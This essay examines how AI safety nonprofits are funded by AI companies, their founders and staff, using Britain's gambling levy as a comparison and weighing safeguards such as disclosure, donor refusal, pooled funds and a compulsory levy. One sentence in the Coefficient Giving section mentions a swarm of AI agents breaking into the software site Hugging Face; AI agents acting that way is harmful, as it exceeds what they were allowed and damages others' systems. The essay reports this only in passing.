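GambleAware's trustees decided in July 2025 to close the charity by March 31, 2026, because the new public bodies would take over much of its work. It had already been using its reserves to keep services going, and they fell from £64.2 million to £44.8 million in 2024/25. The Gambling Commission let GambleAware spend settlement money on existing programmes. The charity also gave emergency grants to 12 organisations whose funding the change had disrupted. A few months after the planned closing date, World Casino News' *GambleAware Closure* (2026) said the closure brought uncertainty but that the levy could strengthen funding.

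Research gained the most from the levy. It received £22.1 million for 2025/26, according to Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*, nearly six times what GambleAware spent on research in its last full year before the levy. Research's share is a fifth of the levy, so the total available to spend seems to have been closer to £110 million than £120 million. The research money has paid for 32 rapid evidence reviews, 19 research partnerships and a centre led by four universities.

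The handover was harder for charities that deliver prevention. LabourList's April opinion piece *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) complained that OHID had refused several independent charities because of a scoring system run by the Cabinet Office, citing unspecified problems with eligibility or financial checks. Older charities with healthy reserves from years of industry donations did pass.

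If that account is right, the checks favoured organisations that had taken the industry's money. *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026) reports, for example, that GamCare had £16 million in reserves as it moved to levy funding. A government has good reason not to give public money to a charity that might collapse. But a new charity that had refused donations on principle could hardly have had large reserves, so OHID could have given it a smaller grant or supervised it more closely.

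On November 6, 2026, OHID added seven organisations to the list (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Bereaved parents founded Gambling with Lives, which campaigns for stricter rules, so its inclusion partly answers the fear that only the industry's old partners would get money. The fund has now provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). That is more than the prevention share of one year's levy, so it presumably covers a longer period.

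Scotland divided its money between public bodies and charities. The Scottish Government's *Reducing gambling harms* lists grants drawn from a total of £7.9 million, including about £1 million each for Public Health Scotland and the RCA Trust, a counselling charity. Even so, in August 2026 Storer described the national support network as delicate in *The fragility of gambling recovery care*.

The Gambling Commission also no longer lets charities receive the regulatory settlements that companies pay for breaking its rules. The money now goes to the Treasury's general fund, according to PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026), partly to avoid a second funding system alongside the levy.

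### Voluntary money in the United States

The US gambling industry still funds research by donating to a charity, the International Center for Responsible Gaming, according to the statement of interests in *Tracking online searches for gambling activities and operators in the United Kingdom*, by Houghton, Dymond and colleagues. When it was called the National Center for Responsible Gaming, the charity kept donors out of grant decisions. On its website, it thanked "generous companies" for helping to commit more than $22 million by 2013, and called this an unprecedented level of private funding.

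The British levy provided more for research in a single year than the American figure of $22 million. That figure is old and leaves out public money, so the comparison is unfair to American funding today. But it shows how little an industry may give while calling its contribution generous. Keeping donors away from individual grants can protect the choice of projects, but they can still decide how much research there will be.

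### What the levy does not fix

The levy gives the state control of the money, and the state also profits from gambling. Duty on online casino games rose from 21% to 40% of yield in April 2026, according to Pound Sterling Live's *UK Gambling Industry Faces Tighter Regulation as Taxes Rise*. When customers lose £100 on these games, the government now collects £40 in duty and £1.10 in levy. A prevention programme that reduced those losses would therefore reduce the Treasury's duty revenue far more than levy revenue.

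This doesn't mean that ministers want people to gamble more. The government justified higher taxes on online casino games partly by citing the harm the games cause, and a duty that makes a product less profitable may also lead companies to promote it less. *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling*, a UK government paper, announced a smaller rise for online betting, from 15% to 25% in April 2027. Still, levy-funded researchers may one day recommend limits that would cost the government a lot of revenue, and the department in charge of the levy is also responsible for the gambling industry. LabourList accused that department of opposing the tax rises, but if it did, it failed to persuade the Treasury.

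The levy also can't quickly replace the people in the field. One researcher told Cassidy and colleagues that no leading researcher in the field had avoided industry money. Heather Wardle, who leads the new research centre, and others disclosed past GambleAware grants in the paper by Forward and colleagues. Excluding everyone with such a history would remove much of the available expertise. The more practical remedy is disclosure like hers, along with enough public money to train researchers who have never needed industry funding.

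Paying the levy also does not oblige a company to share its data. In Macau, casinos paid 1.6% of their gross revenue to a public foundation, and one researcher said she had never failed to get a grant. But academics at public institutions could not enter the casinos without special permission, except at Chinese New Year. When one of these academics asked casinos to help survey their customers, the casinos declined, so he questioned people outside.

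Cassidy and colleagues recommended making access to data a condition of a gambling licence. British gambling companies already need a licence, so the government could require this without letting them choose which researchers to help. The rule would have to protect customers' privacy and genuine trade secrets, and someone other than the company would have to decide which secrets were genuine.

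## How AI safety funding depends on AI companies

AI companies pay no levy for safety work like the one Britain imposes on gambling companies. Governments run some AI safety institutes, but independent groups rely on voluntary donations. By late 2026, many of these groups' largest donors and likely donors had wealth in AI company shares. The most important were Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, and the founders and staff of Anthropic.

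In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation does. AI safety would get only part of it, since many of these donors also care about global health, animal welfare and disease research.

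### Coefficient Giving's connections to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of efforts by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to give away his Facebook fortune. KSL reported in November 2026 that it had directed more than $8 billion to its causes since 2014. In September 2026, Smith wrote that the couple had supplied most of the money and that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion that year.

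Coefficient's grants pay for some of the best-known work in AI safety. In November 2025 it gave $36 million to Redwood Research. Redwood was later one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to study how a swarm of AI agents had broken into the software site Hugging Face in July 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that such groups "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

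In October 2025 Coefficient published a post called *AI safety and security need more funders*. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding in the field and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". "Concentrated" could mean half of the money or nearly all of it, but few funders admit this much about their own dominance. Coefficient is, for example, the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI. Transformer disclosed this in the article, which also reports criticism of Coefficient.

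Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic is the most obvious tie. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. That deals with the personal motive, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. If it pays for Coefficient's grants, Coefficient depends on Anthropic much as the Gates Foundation depends on the companies in its trust. The couple did not disclose the nonprofit's name, so outsiders can't look up what the stake is worth or what it funds. Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops advanced AI, so any Meta shares the couple still own tie them to one of Anthropic's competitors.

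The family connection is closer than anything in the Gates case. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He also works at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of its main safety policy that the company released in February 2026. He, his wife and her brother Dario, the chief executive, were among the sellers in a share sale that Anthropic arranged in April, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. However, Berger, not Karnofsky, runs Coefficient and has been its chief executive since 2023.

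When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. He is right that Coefficient differs from a company foundation, because most of its money so far came from Facebook.

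That may change. Since its reorganisation in 2025, Coefficient has run funds that other donors can join, and it uses its website to seek donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much money would come, because each possible donor would decide individually.

The prospect of that money could influence grantmakers more than the shares the couple already gave away. A grantmaker that wants to advise thousands of newly rich Anthropic employees has a reason not to fund a campaign to stop their work, even if none of them ever mentions the campaign. At New America, Barry Lynn similarly steered Elizabeth Warren away from the annual conference without a donor asking him to.

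In July 2026 Berger said there was a lot of room for other organisations and that he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. More funders would make it harder for one group's mistakes to shape the whole field. But they would reduce the field's dependence on AI companies only if their money came from outside those companies, and people in the field expect most new money to come from Anthropic and OpenAI shares.

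### The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has a much stronger tie to an AI company, because it controls one. In this it resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI finalised an agreement with regulators that left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business while making it easier for investors to profit, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation held about 26% of the company after the restructuring. It is not a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule and the tax on large business holdings don't apply to it.

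OpenAI's nonprofit foundation had assets worth about $167 billion on December 31, 2025, more than any other US charity. The New York Times reported the figure on December 1, 2026, citing a tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. About $140.2 billion was in OpenAI shares, and the other $26.8 billion was in rights to further shares, which are not counted in the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI. The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025.

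The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of what it owned at the end of the year. That percentage is a little misleading, because the foundation gained most of its wealth late in the year, in shares that did not trade on any exchange. Of the $41 million, $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through a programme for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That left very little for AI safety. In 2024, two safety grants totalling $1.95 million made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million the foundation gave away. One went to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and the other to the University of California, Berkeley.

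The foundation has expanded quickly since then. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion with no deadline, and in March 2026 it promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It seems to be keeping the March promise. But $1 billion is 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025, and a private foundation of that size would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year.

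AI safety shares the $1 billion with disease research, jobs, community programmes and children's mental health. The foundation calls most of its safety work "AI resilience", which covers making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or created with AI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads this programme.

The OpenAI Foundation has little of the separation from its company that Hansmann and Thomsen found useful in Denmark. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company, and several of the foundation's senior staff came from OpenAI. A researcher who used a resilience grant to expose a serious flaw in ChatGPT might have to ask Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, for the next grant. His position has two of Thompson's warning signs, wide discretion and a long, close relationship with the company. He may still be scrupulously fair,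 and he knows far more about the models than most grant officers would.

OpenAI's leaders defended the restructuring partly by saying that it would create one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world. A foundation spokesperson said the shares would support its mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. On this view, charity benefits whenever OpenAI's value rises.

Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the financial side, but he thought it was just as important whether OpenAI's product "is serving humanity as they envisioned". Elon Musk made a harsher version of the same criticism in his lawsuit.

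Mittendorf's point describes the foundation's conflict of interest better. If delaying a risky model reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation's shares would lose about $1.4 billion, more than the foundation promised to give away in a year. Someone who judged the foundation by its grants might conclude that the delay was bad for the mission, even if it prevented far more harm than the grants could repair.

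The argument that success pays for charity gets weaker as the OpenAI Foundation gets richer. If it spent $1 billion a year, its $167 billion would last 167 years without any growth. It could lose a great deal of money for the sake of safety and still give more than almost any other US funder. It also has control of OpenAI, which Coefficient Giving can't buy. Its board's decisions about what OpenAI releases will probably affect AI safety much more than its grants will.

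### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic sold them for $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, its charitable promises were worth roughly $250 billion.

| Source | Shares (approximate) | Value at $83 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | $71 billion | The fund, which Anthropic owns |
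| Founders' pledges | 1,360 million | $113 billion | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges made before September 30, 2026 | 240 million | $20 billion | Each employee |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | 550 million | $46 billion | The employee whose gift it matches |

The fund and match figures come from TechCrunch's reporting, as relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The employee figure assumes that TechCrunch's $23 billion estimate used a price of about $95 a share. None of the four promises reserves money for AI safety, although TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that much of the staff's money would go to safety research and groups connected with effective altruism.

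Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, a new entity, in an October 2026 post called *Investing in the public benefit*. The fund starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, and TechCrunch put the next threshold at $124.50 a share. The fund might give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers affected by AI. TechCrunch counted $200 million for research on AI and work as the fund's first commitment.

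Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. It therefore has less formal independence than even the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which was a separate nonprofit with its own board. But Anthropic has not presented the fund as an independent critic of AI companies, which makes the comparison less harsh.

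In October Anthropic said it would publish details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Phil Buchanan, who leads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but told the Associated Press that it was "hard to talk about any of this because it’s all so abstract" (Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions. That restriction doesn't cover the rest of the company, which by March 2026 had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

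The seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is worth more than the fund. Together they owned about 1.7 billion shares on September 30, 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, 80% of that stake would be worth about $113 billion, close to the $112 billion the Associated Press reported. In March, when Anthropic's latest valuation was $380 billion, Transformer valued the same promise at $37.8 billion.

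A pledge is much less secure than a gift, because the founders still own the shares and can decide when to give them and to whom. Dario Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed a separate public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, which is not legally binding, according to Transformer. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, expects the founders to honour their commitments eventually, but says very rich people often give little at first because they are busy.

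Anthropic's employees have a strong incentive to act sooner. For each share a long-standing employee gives to charity, Anthropic adds three more, while employees whose job offers came on or after May 17, 2024 get a one-to-one match. About half of the company's employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. For the gifts they made in August 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense and handed over about 28 million shares in October. Some donors use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that hold the money until the donor recommends a grant, so a gift may take a while to reach a working charity.

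Most of the money from staff cannot arrive before 2027. Like most newly listed companies, Anthropic has a lock-up, an agreement that temporarily stops insiders from disposing of their shares. KSL reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The shares are released in stages. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, which means by about the middle of May.

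### Who controls Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic from putting profit ahead of its mission. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, but it makes no grants. It is meant to have five independent trustees. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026. The trust's special share gives it no right to Anthropic's profits, so it loses no money by restraining the company. The same is true of the nonprofit that holds the golden share in Cafédirect.

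The trust's power has limits. The founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

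Anthropic's employees hold special shares that let them vote on certain matters. thezvi found that they get these almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, so an employee who pledges more gains more say over the company. This could work well if generous employees are also the most careful ones. But it means that many safety groups hope to be funded by the same people who can overrule the trust.

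The Public Benefit Fund gets no such influence, because its shares carry no votes while the fund owns them. The prospectus warns outside investors that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### How a fall in the share price reaches a safety nonprofit

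*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day on the market and closer to $1 trillion by November 28. A price of $83 a share values the company at $1.5 trillion, so a value of $1 trillion means about $55 a share.

Suppose a safety nonprofit plans to spend $10 million next year. A long-serving Anthropic employee has promised it 25,000 shares, and the company will add 75,000. At $83 each, those 100,000 shares are worth $8.3 million, and other donors give the remaining $1.7 million. If the price falls to $55 before the shares arrive, they bring in $5.5 million, and the nonprofit has $7.2 million to spend, 28% less than it planned. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, it can employ 14 fewer.

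The match makes the loss larger. If the company had promised $6.2 million in cash instead of 75,000 shares, the nonprofit would have lost only $700,000. Donors may also give less when they feel poorer. If the employee gave a fifth fewer shares, the matching gift would shrink too, and the budget would fall to $6.1 million.

Selling donated shares immediately protects a nonprofit only once it has received them, and the lock-up lengthens the wait. A careful director would avoid signing a three-year lease or hiring permanent staff based on promised shares. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had relied on money from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost grants he had promised. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic staff would be safer in one way, because nobody would claw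 back money that the donors had earned legitimately.

The promised gift also gives the nonprofit a conflict of interest. If the nonprofit published a report on a dangerous flaw in Anthropic's models and the shares fell by 5%, the gift would lose about $415,000 in value. Most reports would have no visible effect on the share price of a trillion-dollar company, but the few that could move it are the ones that investors, regulators and the public most need to see.

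### Documented and suspected influence on grants

There is much less evidence that AI companies influence safety grants than that Google influenced New America, where emails show a chief executive worrying about a donor. In AI safety, people have mostly documented the opportunity for influence, through the shares, the marriage, the joint chairman and the small number of funders. Coefficient has acknowledged its outsized effect on the field's research agenda, but it would have that effect as a funder even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic.

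Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has made the most direct accusation. Her organisation campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and she has said publicly that Coefficient does not fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A halt would hurt Anthropic, but a funder with no shares in the company might also turn PauseAI US down because it thought protests ineffective or a pause unwise. The refusal alone is therefore weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if Coefficient repeatedly rejected groups that threatened Anthropic while similar funders without ties to the company supported them.

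Another critic, a user of an online forum for effective altruists, expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer predicted that Anthropic's staff would give generously to groups that test models, study how to make them behave as intended, or design moderate regulation, but probably not to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody can check these predictions properly until most of the shares become available in 2027, and even then donor-advised funds may hide some of the evidence.

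If the prediction comes true, the reason may be sincere belief rather than greed. Many Anthropic employees took their jobs because they believe that a careful company should help build advanced AI, and people with that belief would prefer moderate groups even if their shares were worthless. The effect on the field could be large even without any corruption, because researchers who think that nobody should build such systems would have to compete with groups whose supporters have billions of dollars.

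Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends reviews by outside bodies with no financial interest in the company. Soon afterwards, Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic's employees, many of whom have friends in AI safety, could be "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best able to do those reviews. Some evaluators refuse such donations. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. But he was enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff spending money to improve their own industry, because they know more about it than about most other causes.

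Berger's general answer is that philanthropy should pay for checks on AI because governments move slowly and "you don’t necessarily want them [the companies] regulating themselves". This is a good reason for Coefficient to exist, but it assumes that the philanthropy is separate enough from the companies to fund those checks.

The money does not seem to have stopped people in AI safety from criticising Anthropic. Shortly before the listing, several prominent safety figures publicly broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre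 of its work. But the most outspoken critics may be people who don't expect to need donations from Anthropic's employees, and press coverage would miss anyone who stayed quiet to get or keep a grant.

Coefficient's own grantees offer slightly better evidence. Transformer published Elmore's accusation against its main funder, and Redwood Research investigated a serious failure at OpenAI, though OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. An equally thorough investigation of Anthropic by a grantee that Coefficient continued to fund afterwards would be a much harder test.

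## Which safeguards would work for AI safety funding

There is little evidence so far that AI companies' money has changed particular safety grants, so new safeguards would mostly prevent harm rather than repair it. They are also easier to agree on before donations arrive. If an Anthropic employee has already offered a nonprofit $5 million, the nonprofit will find it hard to ignore that offer when writing its rules.

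The older cases tested seven safeguards, with mixed results.

| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Result in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden donors and interests | New America now publishes its donors' gifts but still depends on them |
| Separating investment from grantmaking | Grant staff favouring companies in the endowment | The Gates Foundation kept its oil shares |
| Selling or giving away the shares | A funder gaining when the company does | The Rockefeller Brothers Fund left oil at no apparent cost |
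| Refusing certain donors | Dependence on the industry | Many researchers still took the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's grants |
| Pooling gifts under an independent allocator | A donor rewarding or punishing a researcher | Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute comment on its plans but do not decide them |
| Separate boards | Company managers running the charity | Danish companies performed better, but nobody showed that they did less harm |
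| Compulsory levy | Companies choosing whom to fund and how much to give | British gambling research got nearly six times as much money |

### Disclosure

AI safety groups already do some disclosure well. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000 to Epoch, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving gave it $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, which is about 96% of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. Epoch also works with AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but the list doesn't show what they paid, so readers can't tell how much Epoch relies on them.

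Epoch AI's experience also shows the limits of disclosure. OpenAI funded its development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch admits that it made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding, and says people trust the scores of OpenAI's models less because OpenAI was the only AI company with access to the problems. Better disclosure would have corrected the mistake but left OpenAI with the same advantage. Epoch promised to keep ownership of its later tests and give companies access on equal terms, which is a better remedy.

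Grantmakers need rules about their own finances and relationships as well as their donors. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, required staff who investigate grants to list relevant financial interests, relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is stricter about money, banning staff from owning shares in companies they cover, but it doesn't require reporters to disclose friendships. Open Philanthropy's broader list suits AI safety better, because so many grantmakers, researchers and company employees know each other. But disclosing a conflict to an employer doesn't inform the public, so Coefficient could also publish, with each large grant, whether anyone had to step aside from the decision.

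### Separating, selling and giving away the shares

Keeping grant staff away from investment decisions, as the Gates Foundation does, would achieve little at the OpenAI Foundation, because everyone there knows that nearly all the wealth is in OpenAI. Coefficient's staff also know that its main donors invested in Anthropic, regardless of who manages the stake now.

Selling the shares would do much more, but it is harder than it was for the Rockefeller funds. Most of the shares that Anthropic's employees have promised can't be transferred until 2027, and a foundation with more than $100 billion in one company would push down the price if it sold quickly. The OpenAI Foundation also has a good reason to keep control of OpenAI. If its agreements allow, it could keep the power to choose OpenAI's directors while gradually selling its right to the profits. It could announce a schedule, such as a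 tenth of the shares each year, so that the foundation's directors could not time sales to get a better price or to use what they know about the company.

An irrevocable gift of shares stops the donor from profiting from them, but part of the conflict of interest remains. If an Anthropic employee gives shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund will still have more to give away when the price rises, and the employee will still recommend the grants. The fund could greatly reduce this conflict by selling the shares as soon as it can. One employee who had considered committing all of their equity to charity thought the main benefit would be the signal it sent, because they didn't believe the equity affected their decisions much.

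Epoch does the opposite and invests part of its money in chip and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio, so that it can do more "in scenarios when our work matters most". It is open about this strategy, which is called mission hedging. But investors may use Epoch's research to judge AI companies, so Epoch should also publish the size of its holding.

Selling shares matters more in AI than it did in the Gates case, because a safety report might affect Anthropic's share price, whereas a vaccination grant was not going to affect Exxon's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure inside Anthropic. The company's old safety policy could have required it to pause development if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked those capabilities,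 though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Anthropic's new policy no longer implies a promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky expects this change to make honest assessments easier, and it probably will, but partly because a bad finding now has smaller consequences. An outside researcher paid in Anthropic shares would face some of the same pressure to avoid bad findings but couldn't change the policy.

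### Who refuses AI companies' money

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has one of the strictest donation rules in the field. It takes no money from AI companies, including payment for assessing the risks of their models. By November 2026, it also could not accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR's *Why donate?* repeats this rule beside the donation instructions.

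METR used to be more flexible about donations. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It said it was usually much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

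The current rule still has gaps. Its short public wording covers employees but doesn't mention investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR also accepts money from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Transformer expects Longview to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. If an employee gave to a Longview fund and Longview chose to support METR, the employee would not have directed the gift to METR, so METR could apparently accept it. METR could close this gap by asking the fund where the money came from, as some tobacco rules require.

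METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models and for "significant free tokens", the units in which companies charge for using a model. METR discloses this support, but a company could withdraw it. METR may need access to a model that the company hasn't released, which it can't buy the way an anti-smoking researcher can buy cigarettes in a shop.

Other groups have different rules or none. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, refuses corporate contributions from frontier AI companies and personal donations from their employees. Epoch accepts work from these companies if it keeps full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on gifts from frontier company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or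 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These groups may refuse such gifts, but donors and readers can't tell whether they do.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and plans to have outsiders review some of the reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars the reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and anyone above them in the organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic. They also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company.

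These conditions are good, but they don't mention the reviewers' donors, who may come to include many Anthropic employees, as Karnofsky acknowledged. A reviewer that still held donated Anthropic shares would presumably break the rule. A reviewer that had sold them might not, even if it hoped for another gift next year. It is unclear whether a promise of future shares would count as a financial interest.

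Another condition is that reviewers have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A nonprofit that got 70% of its income from Anthropic's staff would not match that description, even though losing the money could force it to close. Anthropic could fix this by requiring reviewers to publish how much they have received or expect from its employees, and by setting a low limit on that amount.

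The choice of reviewers is better protected. In April, Anthropic gave the power to approve them to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no right to the company's profits (Anthropic, 2026). The trust can also request a review. Without such a request, Anthropic must get one only when a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information an outside researcher would consider important. Reviewers may criticise the company publicly but may not reveal its confidential information.

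### Whether strict refusal would do more harm than good

The best argument against refusing AI money is that there may not be enough other money. By one estimate from early 2025, Coefficient supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it. If every group refused money from anyone with a financial tie to an AI company, many would lose Coefficient's grants and probably close. The public health deans who turned down tobacco money had government grants and other foundations to fall back on.

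Evaluators also compete with AI companies for staff. Barnes wrote that METR needed people who might otherwise work at those companies, and that fundraising limited its hiring because the companies' pay was rising so fast. A rule that left METR with too few good researchers could damage its reports more than a modest donation from an engineer at Anthropic would.

The comparison with tobacco is also unfair to many of these donors. An employee who joined out of concern for safety and gives most of the proceeds away is very different from Philip Morris International. Cigarettes kill many of their users, while AI models may help people do medical research or write software. Someone can consistently want Anthropic to succeed and want strict checks on its models. In this respect AI is closer to the drug industry, where the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Vertex wanted the same medicine to exist.

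Even sincere donors can lead the field to neglect the case for stopping AI development. Refusing their money wouldn't fully solve this, because many evaluators already share the outlook of Anthropic's staff, as Transformer points out. Refusing it would at least remove the financial reason to keep that outlook.

METR's experience suggests that a well-known group can refuse funding. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. Coefficient isn't among the funders it names. METR also tightened its rule over time, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were desperate for money. A new evaluator without METR's reputation might find it much harder to refuse.

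The rule should therefore depend on what a group does. Evaluators that judge a company's models should refuse money from the company, its executives and its employees, because an evaluation is worth little if people don't believe it. A laboratory that studies how AI models work internally can accept an employee's gift with much less risk, since its findings rarely determine whether the company may release a product.

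Groups that do accept such gifts should limit how much they take from any one company's staff. Under METR's old limit, an evaluator with a $10 million budget could have received almost $5 million from a company's employees, and would have had to cut its work nearly in half if those employees stopped giving. With a 10% limit, it would lose at most $1 million, which most organisations could survive.

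### Pooled funds and separate boards

A pooled fund lets Anthropic's employees support safety work without choosing the recipients. If 200 of them give to the fund and an independent committee makes the grants, an employee who dislikes a report can't punish the researcher who wrote it. But if nearly all the money comes from Anthropic's staff, the committee still has a reason to avoid displeasing them as a group. The fund would be more independent if donors committed money for five years, could not earmark it, and came from several companies and other industries.

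AI safety also has few people who could run such funds. In November 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical safety team, which gave out more than $140 million that year, and Longview had six AI grantmakers. One estimate was that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing serious evaluation of AI safety grants. These people tend to know each other. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of its senior staff from Coefficient, and Alexander Berger told Semafor that the two organisations compare notes, as TNW reported. This may improve their decisions, but it also makes their judgments less independent than a grantee might hope.

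If all the money went into one independent fund, a project that its committee misunderstood would have nowhere else to apply. Several smaller funds with different committees would be better. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as its main donors' next AI safety grant. This is partly because outside donors can fund work that the main donors cannot or will not.

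The OpenAI Foundation could set up a separate committee for safety grants, with a fixed budget for several years and no members who work for OpenAI or own its shares. The committee could then fund a study that hurt OpenAI without asking a co-founder for permission. This would be more useful than separating the foundation's board from OpenAI's. A separate board would make the foundation somewhat more independent, but the Danish research suggests that it might care mainly about returns. Anthropic could set up the same kind of committee for its Public Benefit Fund.

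### A levy on AI companies

Leif Wenar told Transformer that companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure unless accountability covered the whole industry. A compulsory levy would partly meet that need, because companies that never donate would also have to pay.

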